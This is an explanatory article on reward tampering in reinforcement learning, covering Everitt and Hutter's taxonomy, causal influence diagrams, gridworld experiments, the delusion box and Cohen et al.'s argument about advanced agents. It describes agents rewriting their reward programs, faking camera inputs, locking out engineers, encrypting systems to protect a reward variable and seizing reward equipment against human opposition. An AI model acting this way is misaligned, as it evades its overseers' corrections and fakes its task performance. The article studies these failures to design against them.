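# Reward function tampering and reward-input tampering: two ways an agent can corrupt its reward process

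## How an agent gets its reward, and where the process can be corrupted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to maximize a numerical score, the reward. The reward stands in for a task. A chess program might receive 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and a self-driving car might receive a positive number for reaching its destination and negative numbers for breaking traffic rules. In real systems, sensors, computers and sometimes human judges determine the reward, and because all of these are physical, an agent may be able to affect them. Reward tampering means raising the reward by corrupting this process instead of doing the task. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, divide the problem in a way that later work, such as *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental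 goals* (2025), still uses. The final version of their paper, from 2021, adds Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as authors.

### The standard setting

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each discrete time step, the environment is in some state s, the agent picks an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). A reward function R(s) assigns a number to each state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards over an episode, meaning one complete run. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future.

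*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of an office robot that collects empty drink cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go back to recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery, so choosing a good policy means balancing the cans the robot could collect now against the risk of a rescue later.

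The same chapter defines the environment as everything the agent cannot change arbitrarily, so a robot's motors and sensors are outside the agent. The computation of reward is also outside, even when it happens inside the robot's casing, because it defines the task. This boundary is sensible for the mathematics, but it doesn't prevent a robot with an arm from reaching the computer that calculates its reward. In the basic model, the reward function R is fixed and the agent can affect its reward only by steering towards different states, so the model has no separate way to represent tampering unless one is added.

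Everitt and Hutter distinguish two reward functions. An agent that maximised the intended reward function would be doing the task the designer has in mind. The implemented reward function, or RF, is usually a program, and it turns information about the world into the number the agent receives. This number is the observed reward, R_t = R(S_t; Θ^R_t), where S_t is the state at time t and Θ^R_t is the parameter of the implemented function. The parameter has a time index because the implemented function may change during an episode. The intended reward for the same state is R(S_t; Θ^R_*), where a star replaces the time index because the task stays fixed.

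Observed and intended reward can differ simply because the designer wrote a bad function. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to do so even when that loses the game. This is called reward gaming, in which the agent collects unintended reward from a flawed function. It is not tampering, because the agent doesn't alter the process that computes the reward.

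### A cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes, and that might simply close its eyes. Suppose the robot's camera photographs an office floor with three scraps of paper on it. A program counts the scraps in the picture and outputs minus the count, here −3, which the robot receives as its reward. The chain runs from the world to the camera, then to the program, then to the number. The reward process includes everything in this chain after the world, and any procedure people use to revise the program later.

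Normally, the robot picks up the scraps, the picture shows a bare floor, and the program outputs 0, which is also the intended reward. But suppose the robot instead logs into the computer and edits the program to return 100 whatever the picture shows. The observed reward is now 100, although the three scraps are still on the floor, visible in the picture, and worth −3 by the intended function. Or suppose the robot tapes a photograph of a bare floor over its lens. The unmodified program then detects no scraps in the picture and outputs 0, although the floor is as dirty as before.

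Reward function tampering changes the program that turns information into reward. RF-input tampering leaves that program alone and falsifies the information that reaches it.

The exact definitions need more care, because people may legitimately update the program and a robot may legitimately turn its camera. The example still shows one practical difference, since the photograph can raise the robot's score only to 0, the best the existing program ever gives, while editing the program can raise it to any value.

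Two related problems are easy to confuse with these two kinds of tampering. The first is reward gaming. If the program gave a reward of 1 for every scrap collected, the robot could throw paper on the floor and pick it up again. The camera's readings would be accurate and the program would be unaltered. The second problem could arise if people kept retraining the program on their own ratings of the robot's work, because the robot might influence those ratings. Everitt and Hutter call this feedback tampering and treat it as another way reward can be corrupted.

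### Rocks and diamonds

To study such behaviour without the clutter of a real office, Everitt and Hutter use a small gridworld, a board of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. It pushes objects around as in the puzzle game Sokoban. The board holds rocks, a diamond and a goal area, and the task is to bring diamonds but not rocks to the goal area. At time t the reward is

R_t = (number of diamonds in the goal area) − (number of rocks in the goal area).

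The agent collects this reward at every step, so it earns more by delivering a diamond sooner. In a ten-step episode, a diamond in place from the fourth step onwards yields a total reward of 7, and one that arrives at the sixth step yields 5. A rock in the goal area cancels the diamond's reward for as long as the rock stays there.

This untampered reward function uses the objects' true positions directly, and nothing on the board can change its formula. Observed and intended reward therefore agree in every state, and the agent can increase its reward only by delivering the diamond sooner and keeping the rocks out. Everitt and Hutter later represent tampering by adding squares that change the formula or its input.

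### Reading motives from a diagram

Ideally, a designer would know before building an agent whether tampering would serve its objective. Everitt and Hutter use causal influence diagrams to work this out. Influence diagrams began as an aid to human decision-makers, but *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict what a machine trained on a given objective has reason to do. The approach has spread, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists reward tampering among several AI safety problems that researchers have modelled with related frameworks.

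A diagram has three types of node. Round chance nodes stand for events and states of the world, square decision nodes for the agent's choices, and diamond-shaped utility nodes for the quantities whose sum the agent maximises, which in reinforcement learning are the rewards. A solid arrow into a chance or utility node means causal influence. A dotted arrow into a decision node is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it chooses. The policy can depend only on this information. The arrows never form a loop.

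The diagram of the untampered gridworld covers three steps, with states S_1, S_2 and S_3, actions A_1 and A_2, and rewards R_1, R_2 and R_3. Solid arrows run from each state to its reward, and from each state and action to the next state. Dotted arrows run from S_1 to A_1 and from S_2 to A_2. The first action affects reward along two paths of solid arrows, A_1 → S_2 → R_2 and A_1 → S_2 → S_3 → R_3. It also affects R_3 through the agent's next action, along A_1 → S_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3, because the agent knows S_2 when it picks A_2.

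An instrumental goal is something the agent can bring about and pursues only because doing so raises its objective. For instance, pushing the diamond to the edge of the goal area earns nothing in itself, but the agent gets the reward by pushing it just a little further. In a diagram, influencing a variable X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to a utility node, because the agent must be able to affect X and X must be worth affecting. S_2 meets both conditions, but S_1 fails the first because no action comes before it. In the office, the robot's wheel marks on the carpet fail the second because the scoring program doesn't use them.

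*Agent Incentives* states the rule as a theorem. For a decision D and a variable X, it compares the expected total utility of an optimal policy with what that expectation would be if X alone responded as though the agent had chosen some other decision d, while everything else followed the actual decision. If the two differ under every optimal policy, the agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on X. This requires a path from D through X to a utility node. If no path leads from D to X, switching to d doesn't change X, and if no path leads from X to a utility node, changing X doesn't change the utility, so in either case the two expectations are equal.

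The theorem covers only diagrams with a single decision, but choosing a whole policy for a Markov decision process can count as one decision. *MONA* (2025), a proposal for training agents on a deliberately short-sighted objective, applies the same rule to agents that act over many steps. An ordinary agent choosing an action has a control incentive on the states and rewards of the current step and all later steps. Under the MONA objective, the incentive covers only the current step.

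*Agent Incentives* gives an example of how a designer might use this. A recommender system chooses posts to maximise clicks. The diagram contains the path posts → opinions → clicks, because posts affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks. The system may therefore have a motive to make the user more emotional and hence easier to predict. The proposed redesign instead rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the original user. This removes the arrow from the user's changed opinions to the reward, so the system no longer has a motive to change them. The posts may still change the user's opinions as a side effect, which the rule does not address. The redesign also fails if the predictive model's training has already captured the effect of earlier posts on the user.

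Information links need another rule, which separates a motive to get better information from a motive to control what is observed. Suppose that the cleaning robot steers by its own camera, while a separate camera on the ceiling feeds the scoring program. Wiping the robot's lens improves the picture that guides its next movement, which helps it clear the floor and earn reward. Every path from the lens to the reward runs through the robot's own later actions, so its only motive for changing the lens is to make the picture more informative, and faking the picture would never increase its reward. If the scoring program used the robot's own camera instead, another path would run directly from the picture to the reward, and the robot might also have a motive to control what the picture shows.

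In general, if every path from X to reward runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only motive for influencing X is to make it more informative. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends calorie intake from a user's step count. Better firmware in the fitness tracker would help the system only by making the count more accurate, whereas more exercise would improve the user's fitness directly. If a path runs through a human supervisor's choice instead, the agent can still have a motive to control X.

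### What a diagram can establish

A diagram can rule out a motive but cannot prove that one exists, because it shows which variables can influence which, but not how strongly. No choice of numbers can create a motive if there is no path. If there is a path, the theorem guarantees only that some choice of numbers would create a motive, and the actual numbers may not. For example, an agent has no reason to edit a scoring program that already gives its maximum reward in every state, even though the diagram has the same arrows as for any other program. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the method also cannot compare the strength of two motives.

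Ruling out a motive also depends on drawing the diagram correctly, because leaving out an arrow assumes that one variable has no direct effect on another. Few people would draw an arrow from a game controller's buttons to the game's code, but Masterjun showed in 2014 that the right sequence of inputs makes *Super Mario World* run arbitrary code. An agent could in principle use such a route to rewrite its own reward. Designers know many of the arrows because they result from their own choices about the agent and its objective. Causal relations that change over time are harder to capture.

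In most cases, Everitt and Hutter use a single diagram to represent both the world and the agent's beliefs about it, reasoning that a sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually learn the relevant structure whether its designers want it to or not. However, a designer can build an agent that plans as if an arrow in the real diagram were absent. The agent's motives then depend on the diagram it plans with, even though the real diagram still describes the consequences of its actions.

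The theory concerns what a capable reward maximiser would have an incentive to do. Everitt and Hutter study incentives because incentives indicate behaviour in the limit of increasing capability and make it possible to compare designs that nobody yet knows how to build. A weak agent may never discover that it can reach the scoring program. What a given system does also depends on its training algorithm, data and random seed, and whether trained models pursue reward at all is a separate empirical question. Everitt and Hutter look for ways to remove the motive to tamper, rather than relying on isolating or encrypting the reward function, because they do not expect such defences to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable.

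## Changing the reward function

A cleaning robot that edits its scoring program to return 100 has tampered with its reward function. But most changes to a reward function are harmless, and the agent's own behaviour often prompts them. Suppose the robot knocks over a vase and its owners then add a penalty for breakages. The robot has influenced its reward function, because the function would have stayed the same if the robot had avoided the vase. Nobody would call this tampering, so a definition of tampering can't include every influence on the function.

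### The intended-RF conditions

A designer who installs a reward function, and perhaps a procedure for correcting it, expects the implemented function to match the intended one as long as certain conditions hold. The final version of Everitt and Hutter's paper calls these the intended-RF conditions. It defines reward function tampering as an agent influencing the implemented function by making one of these conditions fail.

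In the office, the conditions might be that only the staff edit the program and that they can get to the computer when they find a mistake. The robot that broke the vase influenced the program but left both conditions intact. If a power surge scrambles the program, a condition fails, but the robot didn't cause the failure. A robot that logs in and rewrites the program influences it and, in doing so, breaks the first condition.

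An agent can also meet the definition without touching the program. If the robot locks out an engineer who is coming to fix a bug, the faulty program stays in place when it would otherwise have changed. That is an influence on the function, and the robot achieved it by breaking the condition that staff can reach the computer. (If the robot instead misled the staff about its work, so that they "corrected" the program in its favour, this would come closer to feedback tampering.)

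The definition depends on the designer's assumptions. The same edit might be tampering in one system and normal operation in another whose designer lets the robot adjust its own scoring thresholds. This seems unavoidable, since no physical feature of an edit shows whether anyone authorised it. But a designer who has never worked out these assumptions will have trouble saying whether an agent violated them.

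The definition also does not mention intent. The 2019 version of the paper describes an AI system that rewrites its own source code to become more capable and corrupts its reward function in the process. Such a system might meet the definition by accident. Whether an agent would have a reason to tamper is a separate question that requires a model of how the reward function can change.

### The formal model

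Because the computer that runs the reward program is part of the environment, Everitt and Hutter split the full state at time t into two parts, (S_t, Θ^R_t). Θ^R_t is the parameter of the implemented reward function, and S_t, now called the "proper state", is everything else. The observed reward R(S_t; Θ^R_t) and the intended reward R(S_t; Θ^R_*) are computed from the same proper state, so they can differ only if their parameters differ.

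The model also needs a rule for how each part changes. The next proper state depends on the current one and the agent's action, as in an ordinary Markov decision process. The next parameter can depend on more:

S_{t+1} ~ T(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t)

Θ^R_{t+1} ~ P(Θ^R_{t+1} | Θ^R_t, S_t, A_t, Θ^R_*)

The current parameter Θ^R_t appears in the second rule because a program normally stays the same unless something changes it. The state and action appear because the agent may edit the program or go to someone who will. The intended parameter Θ^R_* appears because users who know what they want can change the program to match it more closely. The initial parameter also depends on Θ^R_*, since the designer tried to write the intended function, perhaps with mistakes. If Θ^R_{t+1} always equals Θ^R_t, the model reduces to the ordinary one with a fixed reward function.

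The first rule doesn't contain Θ^R_t. Everitt and Hutter assume that the reward function is private to the agent, meaning it affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if others can read the agent's code. For example, a trading partner might accept a contract only from an agent whose reward function will make it honor the contract. An agent could then have a good reason to change its reward function, unrelated to inflating its score.

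One could also recombine the two parts into a single state, (S_t, Θ^R_t), with a single fixed reward function, and the mathematics would work equally well. Editing the program would then be a move to a state with a higher reward, just like picking up a scrap of paper, so a standard Markov decision process would not be enough to determine whether an agent had tampered. The designer also has to specify which part of the world is the reward function, what it should have been, and under what conditions the two were supposed to match.

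With the parameter drawn as a separate node, the causal influence diagram has two kinds of path from the first action to reward. The designer wants the agent to use A_1 → S_2 → R_2, in which it changes the state that the program scores. Tampering uses A_1 → Θ^R_2 → R_2, in which the agent changes how the program scores the state. This second path continues through Θ^R_3 to R_3 and beyond, so a single edit can raise the reward at every later step. A standard agent maximises the sum of its rewards and has no reason to prefer one path over the other. Everitt and Hutter conclude that tampering with the reward function may be an instrumental goal for such an agent.

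However, the arrow from A_1 to Θ^R_2 also represents legitimate influence, such as calling an engineer to fix a bug. The diagram shows that an agent might gain by influencing its reward function, but distinguishing tampering from legitimate influence still requires the intended-RF conditions.

### Rocks, diamonds and a user

The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld makes this concrete. Everitt and Hutter modify it so that the reward at time t is

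R_t = Θ^R_diamond · (number of diamonds in the goal area) + Θ^R_rock · (number of rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter has its own tile on the board, and stepping on the tile toggles the parameter between −1 and +1. The intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. In the final version of the paper, the board also has a tile for the user, and visiting it restores the intended values.

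The board holds one diamond and two rocks. Suppose the parameters start reversed, with −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks, and the agent has time to deliver any object. The table gives the rewards at the final step for three policies.

| Policy | Θ^R_diamond | Θ^R_rock | In the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, then deliver the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
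| Avoid the user and deliver the rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Set both parameters to +1 and deliver everything | +1 | +1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |

The policy that does the task earns the least observed reward. But the policy with the highest observed reward isn't the worst by the intended reward function, because it at least delivers the diamond. Once the agent can affect the parameters, observed reward is a poor guide to how well it has done the task, and reversing the ranking doesn't correct this.

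The agent that avoids the user never steps on a parameter tile, and whether its behavior is tampering or reward gaming depends on what the designer assumed. If the designer was relying on the agent to visit the user and have its parameters checked, staying away is tampering because it breaks an intended-RF condition and keeps the wrong function in place. If the designer thought the starting values were correct and made no such assumption, the same moves are reward gaming because the agent is only exploiting a badly written function.

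Whether tampering yields more reward than honest behavior also depends on how long it takes and how long the episode lasts, because the agent collects reward at every step. Suppose the honest policy has the diamond in place from the fourth step of a ten-step episode, for a total of 7. An agent that has both parameters at +1 and all three objects delivered from the eighth step gets 3 in each of the last three steps, or 9 in total (leaving out any reward from partial deliveries). If it needs until the ninth step, it gets only 6, less than the honest policy. In a twenty-step episode on the same board, even the slower tamperer would get 36, against 17 for the honest policy.

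In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested a standard reinforcement learning agent on a variant of this board. They borrowed a mechanic from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which words on the board state the rules and the player can change the rules by pushing the words around. The initial rules rewarded diamonds, but there were more rocks than diamonds. The agent quickly learned to push the word "reward" so that the rules rewarded rocks instead, and then collected rocks. It earned more reward than an agent designed not to tamper, but did much worse at collecting diamonds.

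The experiment confirms that an ordinary learning algorithm will learn to tamper when tampering is easy to find. The agent could find the word by chance while moving objects, which it was already learning to do. Breaking into a protected computer would take a longer series of steps that earn no reward until the last one succeeds, and the experiment doesn't test whether an agent would learn to do that.

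### Updates, game bugs and electrodes

Outside a gridworld, no part of the system is labelled Θ^R, so it can be hard to tell which component an agent has changed. Everitt and Hutter give several real and hypothetical examples.

In the clearest example, an agent that receives wireless software updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own. Its update changes the program itself, replacing the reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. The update may even arrive through the official channel and install normally, in which case the only thing wrong is that the agent wrote it instead of the manufacturer.

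A bug in *Super Mario World* lets players run arbitrary code from inside the game. An agent that uses it to maximise its score is a "half-real" example, since the bug exists but the agent is imaginary. Such an agent could rewrite the routine that awards points, so that every jump was worth a million. Or it could leave the routine intact and overwrite its output, by writing a large number directly into the memory location that holds the score.

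The rat example is real and older than the others. According to a biographical memoir of James Olds from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), Olds placed a rat with an electrode in its brain in an open field and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. He noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst. His laboratory then tested the effect in an operant chamber, a box in which an animal can work for a reward. Olds and Milner published the finding in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). Some of Olds's rats pressed a lever for 24 hours without rest, up to 5,000 times an hour, according to Macmillan's textbook figure *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*. Rats will pursue stimulation rather than food and water, according to the review *Dopamine and Beyond*.

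Everitt and Hutter describe the electrode as sitting in the brain's pleasure centre and directly increasing "reward". Researchers first thought the stimulation produced pleasure, but *Seeking motivation and reward* describes later observations suggesting that it drives seeking. Stimulated animals sniff and explore more, and work harder for other rewards. The current does resemble a reward signal in one respect, because it strengthens whatever behaviour produces it.

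The current seems to add a signal after the rat's brain has done any evaluation of food, which makes it more like writing to the score in memory than like rewriting the scoring routine. It doesn't give the rat false information about food, and it need not alter how the brain evaluates food. Each press delivers one brief pulse, so the rat has to keep pressing. The analogy is also loose because experimenters installed the electrode, and the rat only discovered how to operate a reward process they had already altered. And since a rat has no designer, there are no intended-RF conditions for it to break, except in some extended sense.

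### Overwriting the output

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), the predecessor of the reward tampering paper, did not count this kind of case as changing the reward function. It treated corruption of the reward signal and corruption of the reward function as separate problems, because corrupting the signal affects only the reward at the current step, while a change to the function may last. It classed the rats as a case of signal corruption and the self-made update as a case of function corruption.

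They also classify the behavior of a hypothetical automated system administrator as signal corruption. The program finds that a variable in the computer's memory correlates perfectly with its reward, and it raises the variable far beyond the normal range. It then begins to encrypt the whole system with its own key so that nothing can lower the variable again. The encryption fits the 2018 distinction, because an agent that has changed only a number has to keep it from changing back. The 2019 paper nevertheless lists the system administrator, the rats and the self-made update as examples of reward function tampering.

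There is a good formal argument for treating overwriting the reward as a change to the reward function. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models overwriting with a function d, which takes the reward the agent should have received and returns the one it does receive. If the agent rigs its reward sensor to report 1 whatever happens, d returns 1 for every input. A program that computes the correct reward, followed by a d that replaces it with 1, gives the same results as a program that always returns 1. In the later notation, the agent has moved Θ^R to a value at which R(S; Θ^R) = 1 for every S. If the overwriting lasts for a single step, Θ^R takes that value for one step and then returns to normal.

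The argument works only if "reward function" means the whole stage between the incoming information and the number the agent receives. If it means only the scoring program's source code, overwriting the output doesn't count as changing the reward function. The narrower meaning has some practical use, since a security check that compares the program with a stored copy would catch the agent's own update to the program but miss the overwritten score. It is less useful for predicting how long the effect will last. In the gridworld of *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning agents, one tile lets the agent modify its sensors so that the reward in every observation becomes the largest number the software can safely represent, about 10^16. This change overwrites only the output, but it lasts as long as any edit to the program would.

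The broader meaning suits the theory of motives better, because editing the program and overwriting its output both raise the reward without changing the world or the information about it. The 2018 report had already found that the same redesign of the agent's objective removes the motive for both.

The word "wireheading", which comes from the experiments on rats, is used for several of these kinds of tampering, so the word alone does not show which is meant. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses it for agents that tamper with the implementation of their reward, but its example is a board-game program that interferes with the sensor that counts the score, which could equally be a case of falsifying the function's input. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) applies the word to interference with how rewards are "computed or observed". *Reinforcement Learning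 with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) defines a similarly broad corruption function, C_s, which turns the true reward in each state s into the observed one. C_s could be the same whether the agent had edited the program, overwritten its output or held a photograph in front of the camera.

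## Changing what the reward function is told

When the cleaning robot tapes a photograph over its lens, it changes how the camera's picture relates to the floor. The designer wrote the scoring program assuming that scraps on the floor would show up in that picture.

Everitt and Hutter say that an agent tampers with its RF input if it pushes the relation between the task-relevant features of the world and that input outside its intended range of variation. Some variation is intended because the relation changes in normal use. When the robot turns its head from one corner of the office to another, some scraps leave the picture and others enter it, and a designer who mounted the camera on a moving robot expected this. As with changes to the reward function, the distinction between tampering and normal operation depends on the designer's assumptions.

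They define the relation by asking how the input would have differed if someone had changed a task-relevant feature a moment earlier, a definition they call somewhat loose. If a visitor had just dropped a fourth scrap in front of the robot, a clear lens would show four scraps, but a taped lens would still show none. This test alone can't identify tampering, because a scrap dropped behind the robot wouldn't change the picture either. The designer intended the blind spot behind the robot, but not the one the tape creates in front.

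The definition refers to task-relevant features because a definition based on the full state of the world would not count the taped-on photograph as tampering. The full state includes the photograph, and the camera still shows whatever is in front of its lens, so the image relates to the full state just as it did before. Only the relation between the image and the scraps has broken down.

An agent can also exploit a sensor without putting anything in front of it. Everitt and Hutter imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. Their only real example in the final version of the paper is that people build increasingly realistic virtual reality headsets, partly to make their own reward functions respond as if the wearer were somewhere more interesting.

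### A model in which the view can change

The model of reward function tampering gave the reward function the true state of the world, which no real scoring program receives. Everitt and Hutter therefore switch to a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the agent and the reward function have only an observation O_t of the state. They also give the observation function a parameter that can change:

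O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t)

R_t = R(O_t; Θ^R_t)

Θ^O_t describes how task-relevant features currently show up in the observation, and S_t covers those features and everything else that Θ^O_t leaves out. In the office, the scraps belong to S_t and the photograph on the lens belongs to Θ^O_t. RF-input tampering occurs when the agent influences Θ^O_t so that it takes a value outside the intended range. (The second equation shows the simplest case. A reward function may also use the whole record of past observations and actions.)

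The robot's first action can now raise its reward by changing the world, along A_1 → S_2 → O_2 → R_2, or by changing the view, along A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2. As with the reward function, Everitt and Hutter conclude that tampering may be an instrumental goal for a standard agent. Neither route passes through a later value of Θ^R, so a check on the scoring program would find nothing wrong.

A designer can also examine the scoring program more easily than the observation function. The scoring program takes a string of bits, so anyone with a copy can run it on any string and see the output. The observation function takes a state of the world, so finding out what picture a rearranged office would produce generally requires rearranging the office or having a very good model of it. This difference limits the choice of remedies.

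### Fake diamonds

Everitt and Hutter adapt the rocks-and-diamonds board to show this kind of tampering. The board now has one diamond, and the agent and the reward function share a view of only four tiles, up and to the right of the agent. The reward is the number of diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area.

Two special tiles change the agent's view. Each visit to the first adds a fake diamond to one of the four visible positions, and each visit to the second adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to part of a lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all of them disappear.

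Under the honest policy, the agent steps up, steps right to push the diamond into the goal area, and stops. From the third step on, the diamond is in place and the agent earns 1 per step. Under the faking policy, the agent visits the first tile until fake diamonds fill the view, then walks to the goal area. If all four visible positions lie over the goal area, the observed reward is 4 per step, but the intended reward is 0 because the real diamond hasn't moved.

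Preparing the fakes takes time. Suppose the agent has them all in place over the goal area from the fifteenth step. In a twenty-step episode, it collects 4 in each of the last six steps, for a total of 24, compared with 18 for the honest policy. In a ten-step episode, it would collect nothing, while the honest policy would collect 8.

The faking agent doesn't have to push anything, unlike the agent that changed the reward parameters on the earlier board. But faking can earn at most 4 reward per step, because there are only four positions to fill.

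### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied the same problem more abstractly. They imagined a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's senses. The environment sends an observation o^e, the box applies a function d, and the agent receives d(o^e). At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but each of the agent's actions includes a new program for the box to run.

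Ring and Orseau asked which agents would use the box. They modelled their agents on AIXI, an idealised reinforcement learner that no real computer could run, and varied what the agents maximise.

The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to report 1 every time. It may not be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Measured as a share of the maximum reward, using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes full reward if there is no box. The first quantity exceeds the second when

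P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that expects an honest reward of 0.5 will therefore use the box once it is more than two-thirds confident that the box exists, and possibly sooner. If honest work already earns close to the maximum, the agent must be nearly certain that the box exists before the formula guarantees that it will use the box.

The goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations satisfy some goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. Suppose reaching the goal takes ten steps in the real environment, while a forged sequence of two observations would also satisfy it. By Ring and Orseau's argument, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2^(2−10), or 1 in 256. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for predicting its next observation correctly, so it programs the box to produce observations that are easy to predict.

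Only the knowledge-seeking agent consistently declines to use the box. It wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and it can't learn anything about the world beyond the box from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent might be the best basis for a general AI. But *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) objects that the knowledge-seeker's utility function is very specialised, whereas designers want agents for many different tasks. It also notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments about the other three agents, though formal, are not complete proofs. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), even the knowledge-seeker refuses the box only under two conditions. The box must be unable to generate all observations at random with equal probability, since such noise might keep surprising the agent endlessly, and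 the agent must be unable to predict its environment.

Everitt and Hutter cite the delusion box as the origin of the RF-input tampering problem. The box best fits that problem for the goal-seeking agent, whose utility function takes in observations that the box has falsified. The reinforcement-learning agent instead overwrites a reward already computed elsewhere, which is closer to overwriting the scoring program's output than its input. The idea that an agent would seize its reward channel is older than the box. Dixon-Luinenburg (2020), on the forum LessWrong, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an earlier argument that AIXI would do so.

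### One camera or two

An agent that covers its own camera can no longer see where it is going. In the 2019 version of the gridworld, where the agent sees nine tiles, Everitt and Hutter remark that it would benefit from scouting and memorising the way to the goal area before collecting its fakes. The agent has a reason to keep its view informative because of the path O_t → A_t → R_{t+1} in the influence diagram, and this works against its reason to falsify the view.

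If the scoring program has its own camera on the ceiling, the robot can cover that camera and still see as well as before. Everitt and Hutter conclude that separate observations strengthen the net motive to tamper. Ring and Orseau's agents also differ in whether tampering cuts them off from information about the world. The reinforcement-learning agent can replace only the reward in each observation, so it keeps receiving that information. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they lose it. This loss becomes dangerous once Ring and Orseau allow the environment to alter the agent's code, because the agent can't see threats coming. They suggest that a goal-seeker might first look for a safe place and only then turn on the box.

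Sharing one camera between the agent and the reward function is a weak safeguard, because it deters tampering only while the agent still needs to see. An agent that has memorised its route, or has nothing left to do except collect reward, loses little by covering the lens. Sharing may also be impractical, because a camera that suits steering may be badly placed for judging the finished work.

A gridworld in *MONA* shows how little an agent can lose by blocking a camera that is separate from its own view. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, minus 0.01 for each step, in episodes of at most 50 steps. The designer wants only one box in the hole and intends to penalise any more. A camera watches the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. But the agent can first push a box in front of the camera and then push every box into the hole. A second box adds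 1 point and even 50 steps subtract only 0.5, so blocking the camera increases the agent's total reward whenever there is time to do it. It also doesn't obstruct the agent's own view. The camera controls when the episode ends and doesn't feed the reward, so this isn't quite RF-input tampering, but the motive has the same structure.

### Is the world being rewarded, or the signal?

Everitt and Hutter assume that a capable agent will eventually learn the relevant structure of its environment, including the path through Θ^O. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an advanced agent would have reason to look for that path. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* and defends its assumptions in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly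 based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

The thought experiment gives the designer an impossible device, a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera photographs the display, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has to work out what determines that reward. On the "distal" model, reward equals the number on the box. On the "proximal" model, reward equals the number in the camera's image. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so both models fit every past reward equally well. More data of the same kind won't help the agent distinguish them, because each new reward multiplies the probability of both models by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

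The agent can test the two models by holding a piece of paper with a 1 written on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6, and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so it discards the distal model.

The value of the experiment depends mainly on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a probability of only 1 in 100, and controlling the camera's view would raise its reward from 0.6 to 1 per step. Over 10,000 future steps, the expected gain from finding out is 0.01 × 0.4 × 10,000 = 40, far more than the reward the agent could lose during a test lasting a step or two. Over five steps, the expected gain is only 0.02, so the test is probably not worth running.

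*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) contains an earlier form of the argument. It points out that an ordinary Bayesian agent that is unsure whether its reward comes from a keyboard and camera or from its operators' satisfaction would benefit from seizing the equipment to find out.

The 2022 argument rests on six assumptions. The first four lead to the experiment, and the last two concern whether the agent could then secure control of its reward despite human opposition.

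| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person | It does its task well without trying to maximise reward |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Its designers make it pessimistic, so that it avoids gambling on uncertain models |
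| It has no large initial bias against the proximal model | It has only ever encountered a simple, closed world |
| Testing the two models is possible and cheap | It plans only a short way ahead, or has too few actions available |
| With enough possible actions, it can probably achieve whatever no theoretical argument rules out | Its designers seal it off together with its human operator for the whole episode |
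| It can beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible | No agent ever becomes that capable |

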